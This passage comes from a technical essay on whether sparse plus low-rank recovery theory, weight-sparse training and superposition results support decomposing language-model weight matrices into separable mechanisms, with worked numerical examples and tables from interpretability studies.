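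1. Set L to M − S + Z with its singular values soft-thresholded by t.
2. Set S to M − L + Z with its entries, instead of its singular values, soft-thresholded by λt.
3. Add M − L − S to Z.

With λ = 1/√3 and t = 6, one of the starting rules sets every entry of Z to 2. S starts at zero, and only its corner entry ever becomes nonzero.

| Round | L, corner | L, rest of first row and column | L, other entries | S, corner |
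|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.29 | 1.84 | 1.03 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 2.93 | 1.44 | 0.70 | 3.07 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.02 | 0.74 | 4.59 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 5.30 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 5.04 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

In the first round, most of the corner entry goes into L. A rank-one matrix with such a large corner fits the other entries badly, and as these errors accumulate in Z, the excess in the corner moves into S. By the tenth round, the error in the corner is shrinking by about a third per round. The conditions in these theorems are sufficient but not necessary. This matrix is far too small to satisfy dβ < 1/12, yet any λ between 1/3 and 1 leads to the same answer.

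Faster methods drop convexity. Netrapalli, Niranjan and colleagues (2014), in *Non-convex Robust PCA*, alternate between finding the nearest low-rank matrix and the nearest sparse one, and prove exact recovery under the same conditions as for the convex programme. Gradient descent on two factors of L takes even less computation. Cai, Liu and Yin, in *Learned Robust PCA*, report that guarantees for the better methods of this kind require a sparser S, especially when the singular values of L differ greatly. Their theorem permits at most one nonzero entry in 10,000 in each row and column, so it does not apply to matrices of the size found in VPD's language model.

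### Matrices that are low-rank and sparse at once

A matrix with a single nonzero entry has rank one and is as sparse as a nonzero matrix can be. It could belong to either L or S, and nothing in the matrix determines which. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved more generally that the product of a nonzero matrix's own ξ and η is at least 1, because the matrix itself counts as a possible change of both kinds. The other standard failure occurs when S fills one column and exactly cancels that column of L. The sum then has a column of zeros and looks like an ordinary low-rank matrix, with no sign of corruption.

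Sometimes no best split exists at all. Tanner, Thompson and Vary (2018), in *Matrix rigidity and the ill-posedness of Robust PCA and matrix completion*, give this example:

```
[0  1  1]       [1/ε  1  1]     [-1/ε  0  0]
[1  0  0]   ≈   [ 1   ε  ε]  +  [  0   0  0]
[1  0  0]       [ 1   ε  ε]     [  0   0  0]
```

The matrix on the left is not the sum of a rank-one matrix and a matrix with one nonzero entry. The sum on the right differs from it by only 2ε, so the fit always improves as ε shrinks, but the two parts grow without limit. The theorem of Tanner and colleagues implies that such examples also exist among 768 × 768 matrices for rank 10 and any number of sparse entries from 1 to 67. When they ran a range of non-convex algorithms on matrices of this type, the parts diverged. The convex programme avoids the problem because it penalises the size of both parts.

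A decomposition into huge parts that cancel each other would be useless for explaining a network's mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues exclude it in another way. If two components push the output in opposite directions, removing both may change nothing, but removing only one does damage. Their method, VPD, tests many combinations of removals, so it should treat both components as important and penalize both. Robust PCA does not test how removing a part affects the network.

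### Mechanisms tied to single neurons

Some mechanisms in a network are ambiguous in this way. In the expanding MLP matrices of VPD's language model, each of the 3,072 rows contains the weights leading into one neuron, so a mechanism that uses a single neuron occupies a single row. It has rank one because it reads one direction and writes one coordinate, and it is sparse because it fills only 0.03% of the matrix.

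On its own, a mechanism confined to a single row would go into S under the convex programme. For a rectangular matrix, Candès and colleagues take n in the formula for λ to be the larger dimension, which gives λ = 1/√3072. A row placed in L adds its Euclidean length to the objective. Placed in S, it adds λ times the sum of its absolute entries, which for 768 entries is at most half its length. A mechanism of the same overall size that is spread evenly over all neurons and input coordinates would go into L, because it would add almost 28 times as much to the objective in S.

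This separation sorts mechanisms by how many coordinates they involve, which may be unrelated to their function. It also fails when many mechanisms are tied to single neurons, because together they fill every row and S is no longer sparse. Even a few violate the assumption that S's nonzero entries are randomly positioned. Researchers have extended the theory to errors that fill whole rows or columns, as *Compressive Principal Component Pursuit* (2012) notes, but these extensions still assume that the other part is a single low-rank matrix.

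### Separating several low-rank parts

Robust PCA returns only two parts, but a network may have hundreds of mechanisms in one matrix. If the low-rank part L contains 50 of them, separating them is the original problem again, with less favourable geometry. Two rank-one parts U₁V₁ᵀ and U₂V₂ᵀ can always exchange any multiple of U₁V₂ᵀ without raising the rank of either, whereas a low-rank and a sparse matrix can be different enough to rule out such exchanges. Minimizing the sum of the parts' nuclear norms does not help either, since it favours groups of singular directions over the original parts.

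Researchers who separate several low-rank matrices need observations that treat each matrix differently. Strohmer and Wei (2017), in *Painless Breakups*, consider a list of observations

y = A₁(X₁) + A₂(X₂) + … + A_s(X_s),

where X₁ to X_s are unknown n × n matrices of rank r. Each A_k is a known measurement operator, which turns a matrix into a list of weighted sums of its entries. One application is a receiver that picks up signals from many wireless devices at once and must untangle them.

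Strohmer and Wei require the operators to satisfy an extended form of the restricted isometry property. For all low-rank matrices Z₁, …, Z_s, the squared length of A₁(Z₁) + … + A_s(Z_s) must be within a factor of 1 ± δ of the sum of their squared Frobenius norms, so the matrices cannot cancel in the observations. If δ is below 1/5 for matrices of rank up to 3r, a simple algorithm converges to the true matrices. In each round, it adjusts every matrix to reduce the remaining error and then truncates its SVD to rank r.

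No method can succeed in general with fewer than s · r(2n − r) observations, the total number of degrees of freedom in the matrices. Random operators satisfy the condition when the number of observations is a constant multiple of s · n · r. In simulations with up to seven 50 × 50 matrices of rank 5, a faster version of the algorithm needed about 3.3 times the minimum. McCoy and Tropp's convex method also relies on randomness. For example, it can separate a low-rank matrix from an orthogonal one if the low-rank matrix has been randomly rotated.

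When an analyst looks only at a weight matrix, all the operators are the same, so parts can cancel and the condition fails, just as the ordinary restricted isometry property did. The matrix also provides too few observations. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, and a rank-one part has 1,535 degrees of freedom, so the entries can determine at most 384 parts. VPD averages about 415 live subcomponents per matrix, which exceeds that limit.

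The network's behaviour on data can supply the missing differences, but Strohmer and Wei assume known operators, and the causal importances are unknown.

### The delta component is not the sparse part

VPD's split of each weight matrix into subcomponents and a delta component Δ only superficially resembles the split in robust PCA. The subcomponents need not add up to a low-rank matrix, and Δ is meant to be inert, not sparse. VPD keeps Δ small by penalising the squares of its entries.

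To make one part sparse, robust PCA penalises the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which favours sparse matrices, whereas a sum of squares does not. For example, a matrix with one nonzero entry of 10 and a matrix with 100 nonzero entries of 1 both have a sum of squares of 100, but their sums of absolute values are 10 and 100 respectively.

Δ is more like the small, dense noise N that Zhou, Li and colleagues (2010) added to the problem in *Stable Principal Component Pursuit*, giving M = L + S + N. They proved that a relaxed convex programme then recovers L with an error proportional to the noise. But many small entries in Δ can together change the network's output, while a large entry is harmless if no input makes the network depend on it. VPD's language model performs almost as well without its delta components, which is direct evidence that they contribute little on ordinary text.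 In robust PCA, by contrast, S can contain everything of interest, as in the airport example.

### Sparse plus low-rank weights in practice

Engineers use sparse plus low-rank decompositions mainly to make models smaller. OATS, for example, replaces each weight matrix of a large language model with the sum of a sparse matrix and a low-rank one. In *Sparse corruption in low-rank matrix inference*, Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo (2025) compare OATS to robust PCA and report that OATS makes models run significantly faster without retraining and gets the best results on some benchmarks. A related method uses the same structure to save memory during fine-tuning.

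Such results might suggest that weight matrices really are low-rank apart from a few exceptional entries. Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Rope-Net*, found that in image classifiers the error left by a low-rank approximation is not sparse. However, this finding does not settle the question, because truncating an SVD spreads sparse errors over the whole matrix. In the 3 × 3 example, where the true sparse part is a single entry of 5, subtracting the closest rank-one matrix leaves

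```
[ 0.14  -0.32  -0.32]
[-0.32   0.70   0.70]
[-0.32   0.70   0.70]
```

No entry is zero, and the smallest one is where the 5 should be. Liu and colleagues therefore applied robust PCA to the weights instead and retrained the sparse part. This reduced the number of parameters in a 110-layer network fivefold with no loss of accuracy. With a 3.3-fold reduction, accuracy rose by 0.33%. Because they retrained the sparse part, we can infer little from these results about what it contained in the original network.

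Adomaityte and colleagues study the more basic question of when plain PCA can find a rank-one matrix hidden by sparse corruption. In their model, each row of the corruption has only a few nonzero entries on average, however large the matrix. If these entries do not average to zero, the corruption can have a large eigenvalue of its own. For example, if every row contains exactly four ones, then 4 is an eigenvalue, and for large random matrices of this kind the others stay below about 3.5. If the hidden matrix produces an eigenvalue of 3.8, the second eigenvector contains information about it, while the top eigenvector comes from the corruption and is unrelated to the hidden matrix. Adomaityte and colleagues caution that real weights have far more structure than this. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about interpreting the top singular vectors of a weight matrix as its most important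 mechanisms, since a sparse pattern of weights can produce them too.

*D-SLR* (Szolnoky, 2026) proposes keeping some rows of a matrix unchanged and replacing the rest with a low-rank approximation. This suits tall matrices such as embedding tables, which have one row for each token. For a table the size of the one in VPD's language model (50,277 rows by 768 columns), raising the rank by one takes about as many parameters as storing 66 rows unchanged. On embedding tables from language models, using this method to keep half the parameters changed about a tenth as many of the models' predictions as truncating the SVD did.

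Szolnoky also proved that allowing overlap, so that a row can be divided between the sparse and low-rank parts, never lowers the smallest possible error. An overlapping and a disjoint split can therefore reproduce a matrix equally well while assigning the same weights to different parts. Good compression thus shows only that the sum of the two parts is close to the original matrix, not that the parts are mechanisms. Szolnoky does not claim to recover an underlying structure.

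### Sparsity as a rival to rank

In these splits, the sparse part mostly holds what the low-rank part cannot represent. Other researchers define a simple part as a sparse one. Sparsity and rank can give opposite results about which matrices are simple. The 768 × 768 identity matrix has nonzero entries in only 0.13% of positions but has full rank, while a matrix of ones has rank one but no zeros.

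Sparsity also depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the input and output directions by 45 degrees can turn a matrix whose only nonzero entry is 1 into one with four entries of 0.5, while the rank and nuclear norm both stay at 1. For neurons, the nonlinearity gives the coordinates a special role. The coordinates of a transformer's main activation vector have no such role in principle, although training may still favour them.

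*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a trained weight matrix by the product of two sparse matrices. This gives a sum of rank-one parts, like the subcomponents in SPD and VPD, except that each read and write vector has few nonzero entries. The method, SWD, fixes the total number of nonzero entries and minimises the error in the matrix's outputs on sample activations. It can also work without data by treating all input directions as equally important. The problem is NP-hard, so SWD uses a heuristic that updates the two factors in turn and keeps only as many entries as the limit allows.

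Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix at a time in several language models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They looked for circuits, small sets of parts that perform a given task, such as choosing the right pronoun. They tested whether a circuit was sufficient by fixing all the other parts at their average activation, and whether it was necessary by fixing the circuit's own parts instead. When the replaced matrices matched the original model equally well, SWD generally needed fewer parts and fewer nonzero connections than the alternatives, and it used less than 1% of the training data they used. In GPT-2 small, SWD also worked for all 48 attention and MLP matrices at once, after some fine-tuning.

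The comparison with VPD has two weaknesses. VPD with its original loss did not match the model closely enough to be compared, so Yan and colleagues used a variant they trained to reproduce the matrix's own outputs. Counting connections also favours SWD by design, because a subcomponent with dense read and write vectors in a 768 × 768 matrix has 1,536 connections. SWD's smaller number of parts is therefore better evidence in its favour than its smaller number of connections. However, SWD does not train its parts to be removable in any combination, and no theorem shows that its factorisation is unique.

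### Networks trained with sparse weights

Another option is to make the network sparse from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. An analyst can inspect the remaining weights directly, so decomposition is almost unnecessary.

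They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task they removed as many nodes as possible, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a component reads from or writes to the main activation vector. They removed a node by fixing it at its average value. The remaining circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models of comparable ability.

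One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The same neurons and attention channels have 32 other connections to the rest of the network that are not part of this circuit.

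It is harder to tell whether such circuits faithfully describe the complete model. Fixing all the other nodes preserved performance on the task, and fixing the circuit's nodes destroyed it. But the pruning procedure selects circuits that perform well when the other nodes are fixed, and it tests only one setting of those nodes. It could discard two nodes that the model uses but whose effects cancel, as in the example from Bushnaq and colleagues. Yan and colleagues also point out that the results of circuit tests can depend on the value at which the removed nodes are fixed.

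A prediction about the complete model provides better evidence. In the circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested, an attention head averages a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. The unpruned model made these mistakes, as did dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also found that only some individual nodes keep the same meaning across all the training data.

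In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined that question for single weights, without choosing a task first. They set one MLP weight to zero, collected the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules describing those places. To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. They excluded rules that applied to more than half of the text.

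| Model | Weights with a rule that passed on new text | Weights with a rule that passed reliably on ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35% | 15% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5% | 0.4% |

These percentages cover only nonzero weights. Sparse training helps by a factor of about six for the two models trained on simple stories, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short rule that passes reliably. A rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes, so a weight whose rule passes could still be one piece of a larger mechanism.

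Sparse training also takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training a dense model of comparable ability, according to a figure cited by Yan and colleagues. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. To study existing dense models, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate between the two models' activations at every layer. They describe the results as preliminary. This approach explains a dense model through a second network with different weights, so it does not provide a way to divide the original weights.

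## Whether trained weights meet the assumptions

The recovery theorems assume that the unknown matrix has low rank, that its singular vectors are spread over many coordinates, and that any noise is small, random or sparse. Parameter decomposition also assumes parameter linearity, meaning that a network's weights are the sum of the weights of its mechanisms, so subtracting one mechanism's weights removes that mechanism. Training is not designed to produce any of these properties, but researchers have measured several of them in trained networks.

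### Singular values after training

A network's weights start out random, and random matrices are not low-rank. If a large m × n matrix (m ≤ n) has independent random entries with standard deviation σ, its singular values follow the Marchenko–Pastur law and lie between σ(√n − √m) and σ(√n + √m). With σ = 0.02, the range is 0 to 1.11 for a 768 × 768 matrix and 0.55 to 1.66 for a 768 × 3,072 matrix. In the square matrix, only about ten of the 768 singular values are below 1% of the largest, and the top 390 or so account for 90% of the squared Frobenius norm.

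Any low-rank structure therefore has to come from training, and it should show up as a departure from the law. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) looked for such departures in the language models BERT, Pythia and eight-billion-parameter Llama. In all three models, the query matrices had many singular values above the random range. The attention-output matrices, which write the heads' results back to the main activation vector, stayed much closer to that range.

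The outlying singular values reflect something the models learned. Staats and colleagues compared each matrix's singular read vectors with the principal directions of its input activations, the perpendicular directions along which those activations vary most. In one of BERT's MLP matrices, the read vectors of outlying singular values had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with some principal direction. A random vector in 768 dimensions would have a highest similarity of a little over 0.1 with any principal direction.

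The MLP matrices of BERT and Pythia had outliers among their small singular values as well as their large ones, and the read vectors of the small outliers also matched the activations. We therefore can't think of these weights as a low-rank matrix plus leftover randomness, as we could if all the outliers were large. In Pythia, the read vectors with large singular values began to align with the activations within the first 1,000 training steps, and those with small singular values only much later. Like a mechanism with small weights, a direction with a small singular value can still matter if the activations along it are large.

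Staats and colleagues removed groups of singular values from BERT and Pythia, and the models got worse most where the spectrum departed from the random law. The smallest values could seem unimportant before fine-tuning on a specific task, but removing them after fine-tuning made the models significantly worse. The researchers warn that pruning these values could also undo a model's alignment training. Methods that discard or heavily shrink small singular values therefore risk losing learned structure.

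A network can also depend on a matrix whose spectrum looks random. The singular values of attention-output matrices show little sign of training, but every attention head's result has to pass through one of these matrices.

### Weight decay as a nuclear norm penalty

Attention also contains matrices that are low-rank by design. In VPD's language model, each of the six heads in a layer has 128 dimensions, so the product of a head's value and output matrices is 768 × 768 but has rank at most 128.

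Training can lower the rank of such products further. Weight decay is a standard technique that pulls all weights towards zero, much like a penalty on their squares. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, studied its effect on two matrices that a network multiplies together. The starting point is an inequality that holds for any A and B:

‖ABᵀ‖₊ ≤ ½ (‖A‖² + ‖B‖²),

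where the left side is the nuclear norm of the product. The two sides are equal if AᵀA = BᵀB. For example, the outer product of vectors of lengths 8 and 2 has a nuclear norm of 16, while the right side is ½(64 + 4) = 34. Changing both lengths to 4 leaves the product as it was and lowers the right side to 16.

Kobayashi and colleagues proved that every local minimum with the squared penalty on A and B is also a local minimum with a nuclear norm penalty on ABᵀ, among matrices of the rank that A and B allow. In idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the difference between the two objectives shrinks exponentially during training, provided the weights stay bounded. The squared penalty can therefore act like a nuclear norm penalty before the network converges, which matters because developers of large language models rarely train them to convergence.

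A linear network shows the difference between penalising a product's factors and penalising a single matrix. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong, a penalty of strength λ on the factors subtracts λ from each singular value, which is the soft-thresholding described earlier. The same penalty on a single matrix divides each singular value by 1 + λ. With λ = 0.4, the results are:

| Singular value without the penalty | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
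|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on two factors | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Penalty on a single matrix | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

Weight decay lowers the rank of a matrix product only when it is applied to the factors rather than to the product itself. In experiments with language and vision models, Kobayashi and colleagues found that weight decay significantly reduced the rank of both the query–key and the value–output products. They also saw signs of this in the published weights of Llama 2. The lower rank can harm language models, and using a separate weight decay for the attention layers had advantages. Some of the low rank in attention is therefore a side effect of training with weight decay, and does not necessarily mean that the task requires few mechanisms.

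Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD's language model with a weight decay of 0.1, the same value as for GPT-3 and Llama 2, which pushed its value–output products toward low rank. The theorem does not directly cover its query–key products. The model represents word order by rotating queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions, so the loss depends on more than the product of the two matrices. Even if these products are low-rank, the separate query, key, value and output matrices that VPD decomposes need not be.

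### Fine-tuning updates

The change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix is more likely to have low rank than the matrix itself. Engineers often impose low rank on this change with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original matrix and trains two narrow matrices whose product is added to it. The emoticon fine-tuning that outperformed Bushnaq and colleagues' manual edit used LoRA. Kobayashi and colleagues' result also applies to LoRA when the two narrow matrices are trained with weight decay.

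LoRA's success shows that a low-rank change is often enough, but not that unrestricted fine-tuning would produce one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) provides indirect evidence from 33 models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose such as believing a false fact. The researchers averaged the change that fine-tuning made to activations over the first few tokens of unrelated web text. An AI agent given information derived from this average was more than twice as good at identifying the fine-tuning's purpose as agents that could only question the models. Part of the update must therefore shift activations in much the same way for any text, which requires very few write directions. However, the researchers did not measure the rank of the updates. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data also mostly removed the shift, so simple updates may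 be peculiar to narrow training data.

Splitting a low-rank update into rank-one parts would still be ambiguous, though much less so than splitting a full-rank matrix. The choice of parts has 8 × 7 = 56 degrees of freedom for an update of rank eight and 589,056 for an invertible 768 × 768 matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying VPD to such updates, which would supply the missing information about which parts the network uses on which inputs.

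### Counting the live subcomponents

VPD's results offer another way to estimate how much rank a network uses. Each of the 24 matrices in its language model can have a rank of up to 768, which makes 4,608 per layer and 18,432 in total. The 9,972 live subcomponents amount to just over half of that, with large differences between layers:

| Layer | Live subcomponents | Share of the maximum rank | Average number in use at a position |
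|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 80% | 44.6 |
| Second | 848 | 18% | 18.9 |
| Third | 1,943 | 42% | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 75% | 92.0 |
| All | 9,972 | 54% | 205.0 |

No matrix in the second layer can have more than 768 live subcomponents. The query, key, value and output matrices have 15, 48, 226 and 97, which leaves 462 for the two MLP matrices together. In the first layer, the totals are not enough to tell whether any matrix exceeds 768. The query and key matrices can have at most 512 each, because VPD gave them no more. The other four must therefore have at least 2,685 in total, so at least one of them has 672 or more.

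If VPD has correctly identified the live subcomponents, the part of the second layer's weights that the model needs has low rank. The subcomponents of each matrix in that layer could also be linearly independent, as the classical uniqueness theorem for tensors requires. A matrix with more than 768 subcomponents could not meet that requirement.

The counts do not show that the original matrices have low rank, because the dead subcomponents and the delta components contain the rest of each matrix. If a query matrix has full rank, its delta component must have a rank of at least 256, because 512 subcomponents can account for at most 512 of the 768 dimensions.

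They also do not rule out superposition. The query, key and value matrices and the first MLP matrix all read from the same 768-entry activation vector, so a layer may use more than 768 read directions even if no single matrix does. A single subcomponent may also combine several mechanisms, as the theoretical network with 64 circuits showed. The low count in the second layer could also result from a faulty decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues found unusually many interactions between that layer's MLP subcomponents and took this as a possible sign that its decomposition is "somewhat pathological".

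### Incoherence

In matrix completion, incoherence means that a matrix's singular vectors do not line up with the directions of observation. When a network's inputs serve as observations, the principal directions of the activations are a natural choice for these directions, and Staats and colleagues' results show that the singular vectors of trained matrices often line up with them. A read vector with a similarity of 0.5 to one of 768 principal directions has a coherence of at least 768 × 0.25 = 192, on a scale from 1 to 768. A ten-dimensional space containing this vector has a coherence of at least 19. Even at a coherence of 1, Recht's bound on the number of observations exceeds the number of entries in such a matrix, and the bound grows at least in proportion to coherence.

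Large language models often have a few activation coordinates with far larger values than the others, and a few individual weights with an outsized effect on the output. Engineers often have to treat these separately when they store models at low numerical precision. One large weight is enough to violate incoherence. Suppose a 768 × 768 matrix has random entries with a standard deviation of 0.02, except for a single entry of 3. The random part has no singular value above about 1.11, so the largest singular value of the whole matrix comes from the single entry. The corresponding singular vectors almost coincide with coordinate directions and have a coherence above 700.

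VPD's attention subcomponents appear to be spread more evenly, at least across heads. In the second layer, no query or key subcomponent is confined to a single head. The write vector of a subcomponent confined to one head would have at most 128 nonzero coordinates out of 768, so its coherence would be at least 6. A query subcomponent that responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems" comes fairly close, with nearly all its weight in two of the six heads.

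Some uniqueness results, such as Rauchensteiner's for networks with one hidden layer, use "incoherence" in a different sense, to mean that the parts overlap little with one another. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that the second layer's heads read from and write to, giving more weight to directions in which the activations vary. Compared with random matrices, the read directions of different heads overlapped about as much or slightly less, and the write directions about as much or slightly more. This is roughly what such theorems need, but the comparison was between whole heads, not individual mechanisms.

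When every weight is known, there are no missing entries to fill in, so the analyst doesn't need incoherence for that purpose. High coherence is still a problem for an analyst who wants to separate a low-rank part from a sparse one, or to learn about a mechanism that only rare inputs activate.

### Interference weights

Superposition adds something to the weights that looks like noise but is not random. In the pentagon model, the matrix WᵀW connects the five inputs to the five outputs. Ideally it would be the 5 × 5 identity, so that each input affected only its own output. But W has only two rows, so WᵀW has rank two and must contain other entries:

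```
[ 1     0.31 -0.81 -0.81  0.31]
[ 0.31  1     0.31 -0.81 -0.81]
[-0.81  0.31  1     0.31 -0.81]
[-0.81 -0.81  0.31  1     0.31]
[ 0.31 -0.81 -0.81  0.31  1   ]
```

The 20 off-diagonal entries are interference weights, by-products of fitting five features into two dimensions. Stable principal component pursuit, the version of robust PCA that allows for noise, guarantees an error at most proportional to the size of the noise. With the interference as the noise, that guarantee is useless here, because the squared interference weights sum to 7.5 and the squared useful weights to only 5.

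The interference isn't sparse either, since it fills every off-diagonal position. It also depends strongly on the useful weights. It cancels them exactly in three of the five dimensions, so the sum has rank two.

Robust PCA would therefore not recover the identity as the sparse part of this matrix, even though the identity is sparse. With λ = 1/√5, that split has a total penalty of 8.24, of which 6 is the nuclear norm of the interference. Leaving the sparse part empty and putting all of WᵀW into the low-rank part has a penalty of only 5. The convex programme minimises the total penalty, so it would not return the split that separates the mechanisms from the compressed matrix.

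Interference weights are harmless in the pentagon model only because the bias and the ReLU remove their effects when few features are active. Whether they are harmless therefore depends on the network and its inputs, and we cannot determine it from the size or arrangement of the weights, which are what the theorems constrain.

Attention can play the same role in a language model. The query subcomponent for linking verbs responds strongly to most of them, but it usually affects the output only when a word like "it" or "there" comes before the verb, as in "it is" or "there seems". Bushnaq and colleagues explain that a query influences attention only if there is a matching key, and "she is" usually doesn't provide one.

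VPD is not meant to reproduce activity that does not affect the output. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that a decomposition that matched all the internal activations exactly would also reproduce a lot of superposition noise. When they added a loss for matching the activations, the error under random masks fell only from 0.41 to 0.33.

Interference from many unused mechanisms can still add up under an adversarial mask. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that the unused mechanisms are then somewhat involved in computing the output. Leaving them out makes the description slightly wrong but much shorter, and they think this is usually worthwhile.

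### A counterexample to parameter linearity

Interference complicates parameter linearity, but a matrix can violate the assumption even without any nonlinearity. Suppose a network represents three features in a plane by unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

A layer multiplies every activation by 5, so its weight matrix is 5 times the identity. It seems natural to split this matrix into three mechanisms, one for each feature, with the rank-one parts 5v₁v₁ᵀ, 5v₂v₂ᵀ and 5v₃v₃ᵀ. Each part alone gives the correct output for its own feature. But they add up to the wrong matrix:

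```
[5  0]     [ 1.25  -2.17]     [1.25  2.17]     [7.5  0  ]
[0  0]  +  [-2.17   3.75]  +  [2.17  3.75]  =  [0    7.5]
```

Reducing the factor from 5 to 10/3 corrects the sum but makes each part too weak on its own. The first feature's part supplies 3.33 of the required 5, and the other two together supply the remaining 1.67. All three parts are therefore needed for every feature, whereas two perpendicular parts would be enough. The shortfall grows with the amount of superposition. If n directions are spread evenly over d dimensions, each part supplies only d/n of its feature's output.

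VPD's delta component cannot make the original parts a valid decomposition. VPD requires that removing the delta component not change the output. To correct the sum of the parts, the delta component would have to be −2.5 times the identity, and removing it would raise the output from 5 to 7.5.

One reply is that this matrix should count as a single component of rank two, because no change to the weights could remove just one of the three features. Since v₁ = −(v₂ + v₃), any matrix that multiplies v₂ and v₃ by 5 must do the same to v₁. Listing three separately removable mechanisms would therefore imply edits that are impossible. The list would also be needlessly long, since with a hundred million features in the plane, it would need a hundred million parts to describe a matrix with four entries.

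This reply is convincing for a purely linear layer, and it agrees with an experiment in which Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix into the pentagon model and SPD found two subcomponents rather than five. It means that features are different from mechanisms, and that a matrix can carry many more features than it has mechanisms. The columns of the pentagon's own W are separate mechanisms because each acts on a different input coordinate, so removing one doesn't affect the others.

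### Mechanisms that share neurons

Nonlinear layers pose a harder problem because several mechanisms may use the same neuron. Suppose one mechanism gives a ReLU neuron an input of 0.5 and the neuron's bias is −0.4, so its output is 0.1. If interference from an unused mechanism adds 0.2 to the input, the output rises to 0.3. If the rest of the network has adapted to the larger value, subtracting the unused mechanism will change the result.

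Researchers have designed networks that avoid this problem. In the theoretical network with 64 circuits, only one circuit runs at a time, so subtracting the others changes nothing. Researchers have also designed large networks made of many small ones. They copy the weights of each small network onto a different random selection of neurons in the large one and add up the copies. Parameter linearity then holds by construction, apart from a little interference.

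In theory, networks like these can compute many more functions than they have neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* constructs a network with one hidden layer that approximately computes the logical AND of every pair of features, which is 4,950 functions for 100 features. Adler and Shavit proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of tasks, computing m features in superposition takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons and m log m parameters.

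If the unspecified constants are ignored, a 768 × 768 matrix has enough entries (589,824) for about 54,000 features. Kruskal's theorem guarantees a unique decomposition for at most 1,534 rank-one parts. A layer could therefore satisfy parameter linearity and still contain far more mechanisms than the uniqueness theorems cover.

### The dispute over compressed computation

Whether training produces networks of this kind is less clear. The best-known candidate was Braun and colleagues' toy network, which computes x + ReLU(x) for 100 inputs with 50 neurons. They called it a model of compressed computation. If it assigned one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignored the other 50, the mean squared error would be about 0.083 per active input. The trained network's error is about 0.06, which suggests its neurons compute more than 50 functions.

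*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* attributes this advantage to an unintended effect of the design. The term x bypasses the neurons through a fixed random embedding, and because the embedding's directions are not exactly perpendicular, each input leaks slightly into the other outputs. The neurons can lower the error by correcting this leakage. When the researchers separated the leakage from the ReLU functions, the network's advantage grew with the amount of leakage and disappeared without it. The directions the neurons used also lay mostly in a 50-dimensional space determined by the leakage.

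This changes how we should interpret the disagreement between APD and SPD over the matrix leading out of the neurons. APD's 100 parts seemed correct when the network appeared to contain 100 separate mechanisms. SPD's single component of rank 50 fits better with a network whose neurons mostly correct a linear error in 50 dimensions, although this does not prove SPD right.

A modified version of the network does seem to compute in superposition. It has no bypass, and its training minimises the fourth power of the errors instead of the square. An error of 1 on half the functions and an error of 0.71 on all of them have the same mean square, but the second has half the mean fourth power, so training no longer favours ignoring half the functions. The network computes all 100 about equally well, using five to seven neurons for each, so a typical neuron helps compute about 12 functions. It is a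 better test of parameter linearity than the original because its neurons are shared and the solution is largely known.

### Subtraction in a language model

Experiments on VPD's language model test linearity more directly. Bushnaq and colleagues subtracted the second layer's query subcomponents, each a rank-one matrix, one at a time. Subtracting one of them greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in each of the several heads that had attended strongly to those tokens. Subtracting any of the others had no distinguishable effect.

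Another experiment concerned how the model completes "<u,v" with a closing angle bracket. Bushnaq and colleagues removed two MLP subcomponents in different layers from the original model:

| Subcomponents removed | Probability of ">" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.547 | 0.19 |
| One in the fourth layer | 0.158 or 0.243 | −1.67 or −1.14 |
| One in the third layer | 0.243 or 0.158 | −1.14 or −1.67 |
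| Both | 0.046 | −3.03 |

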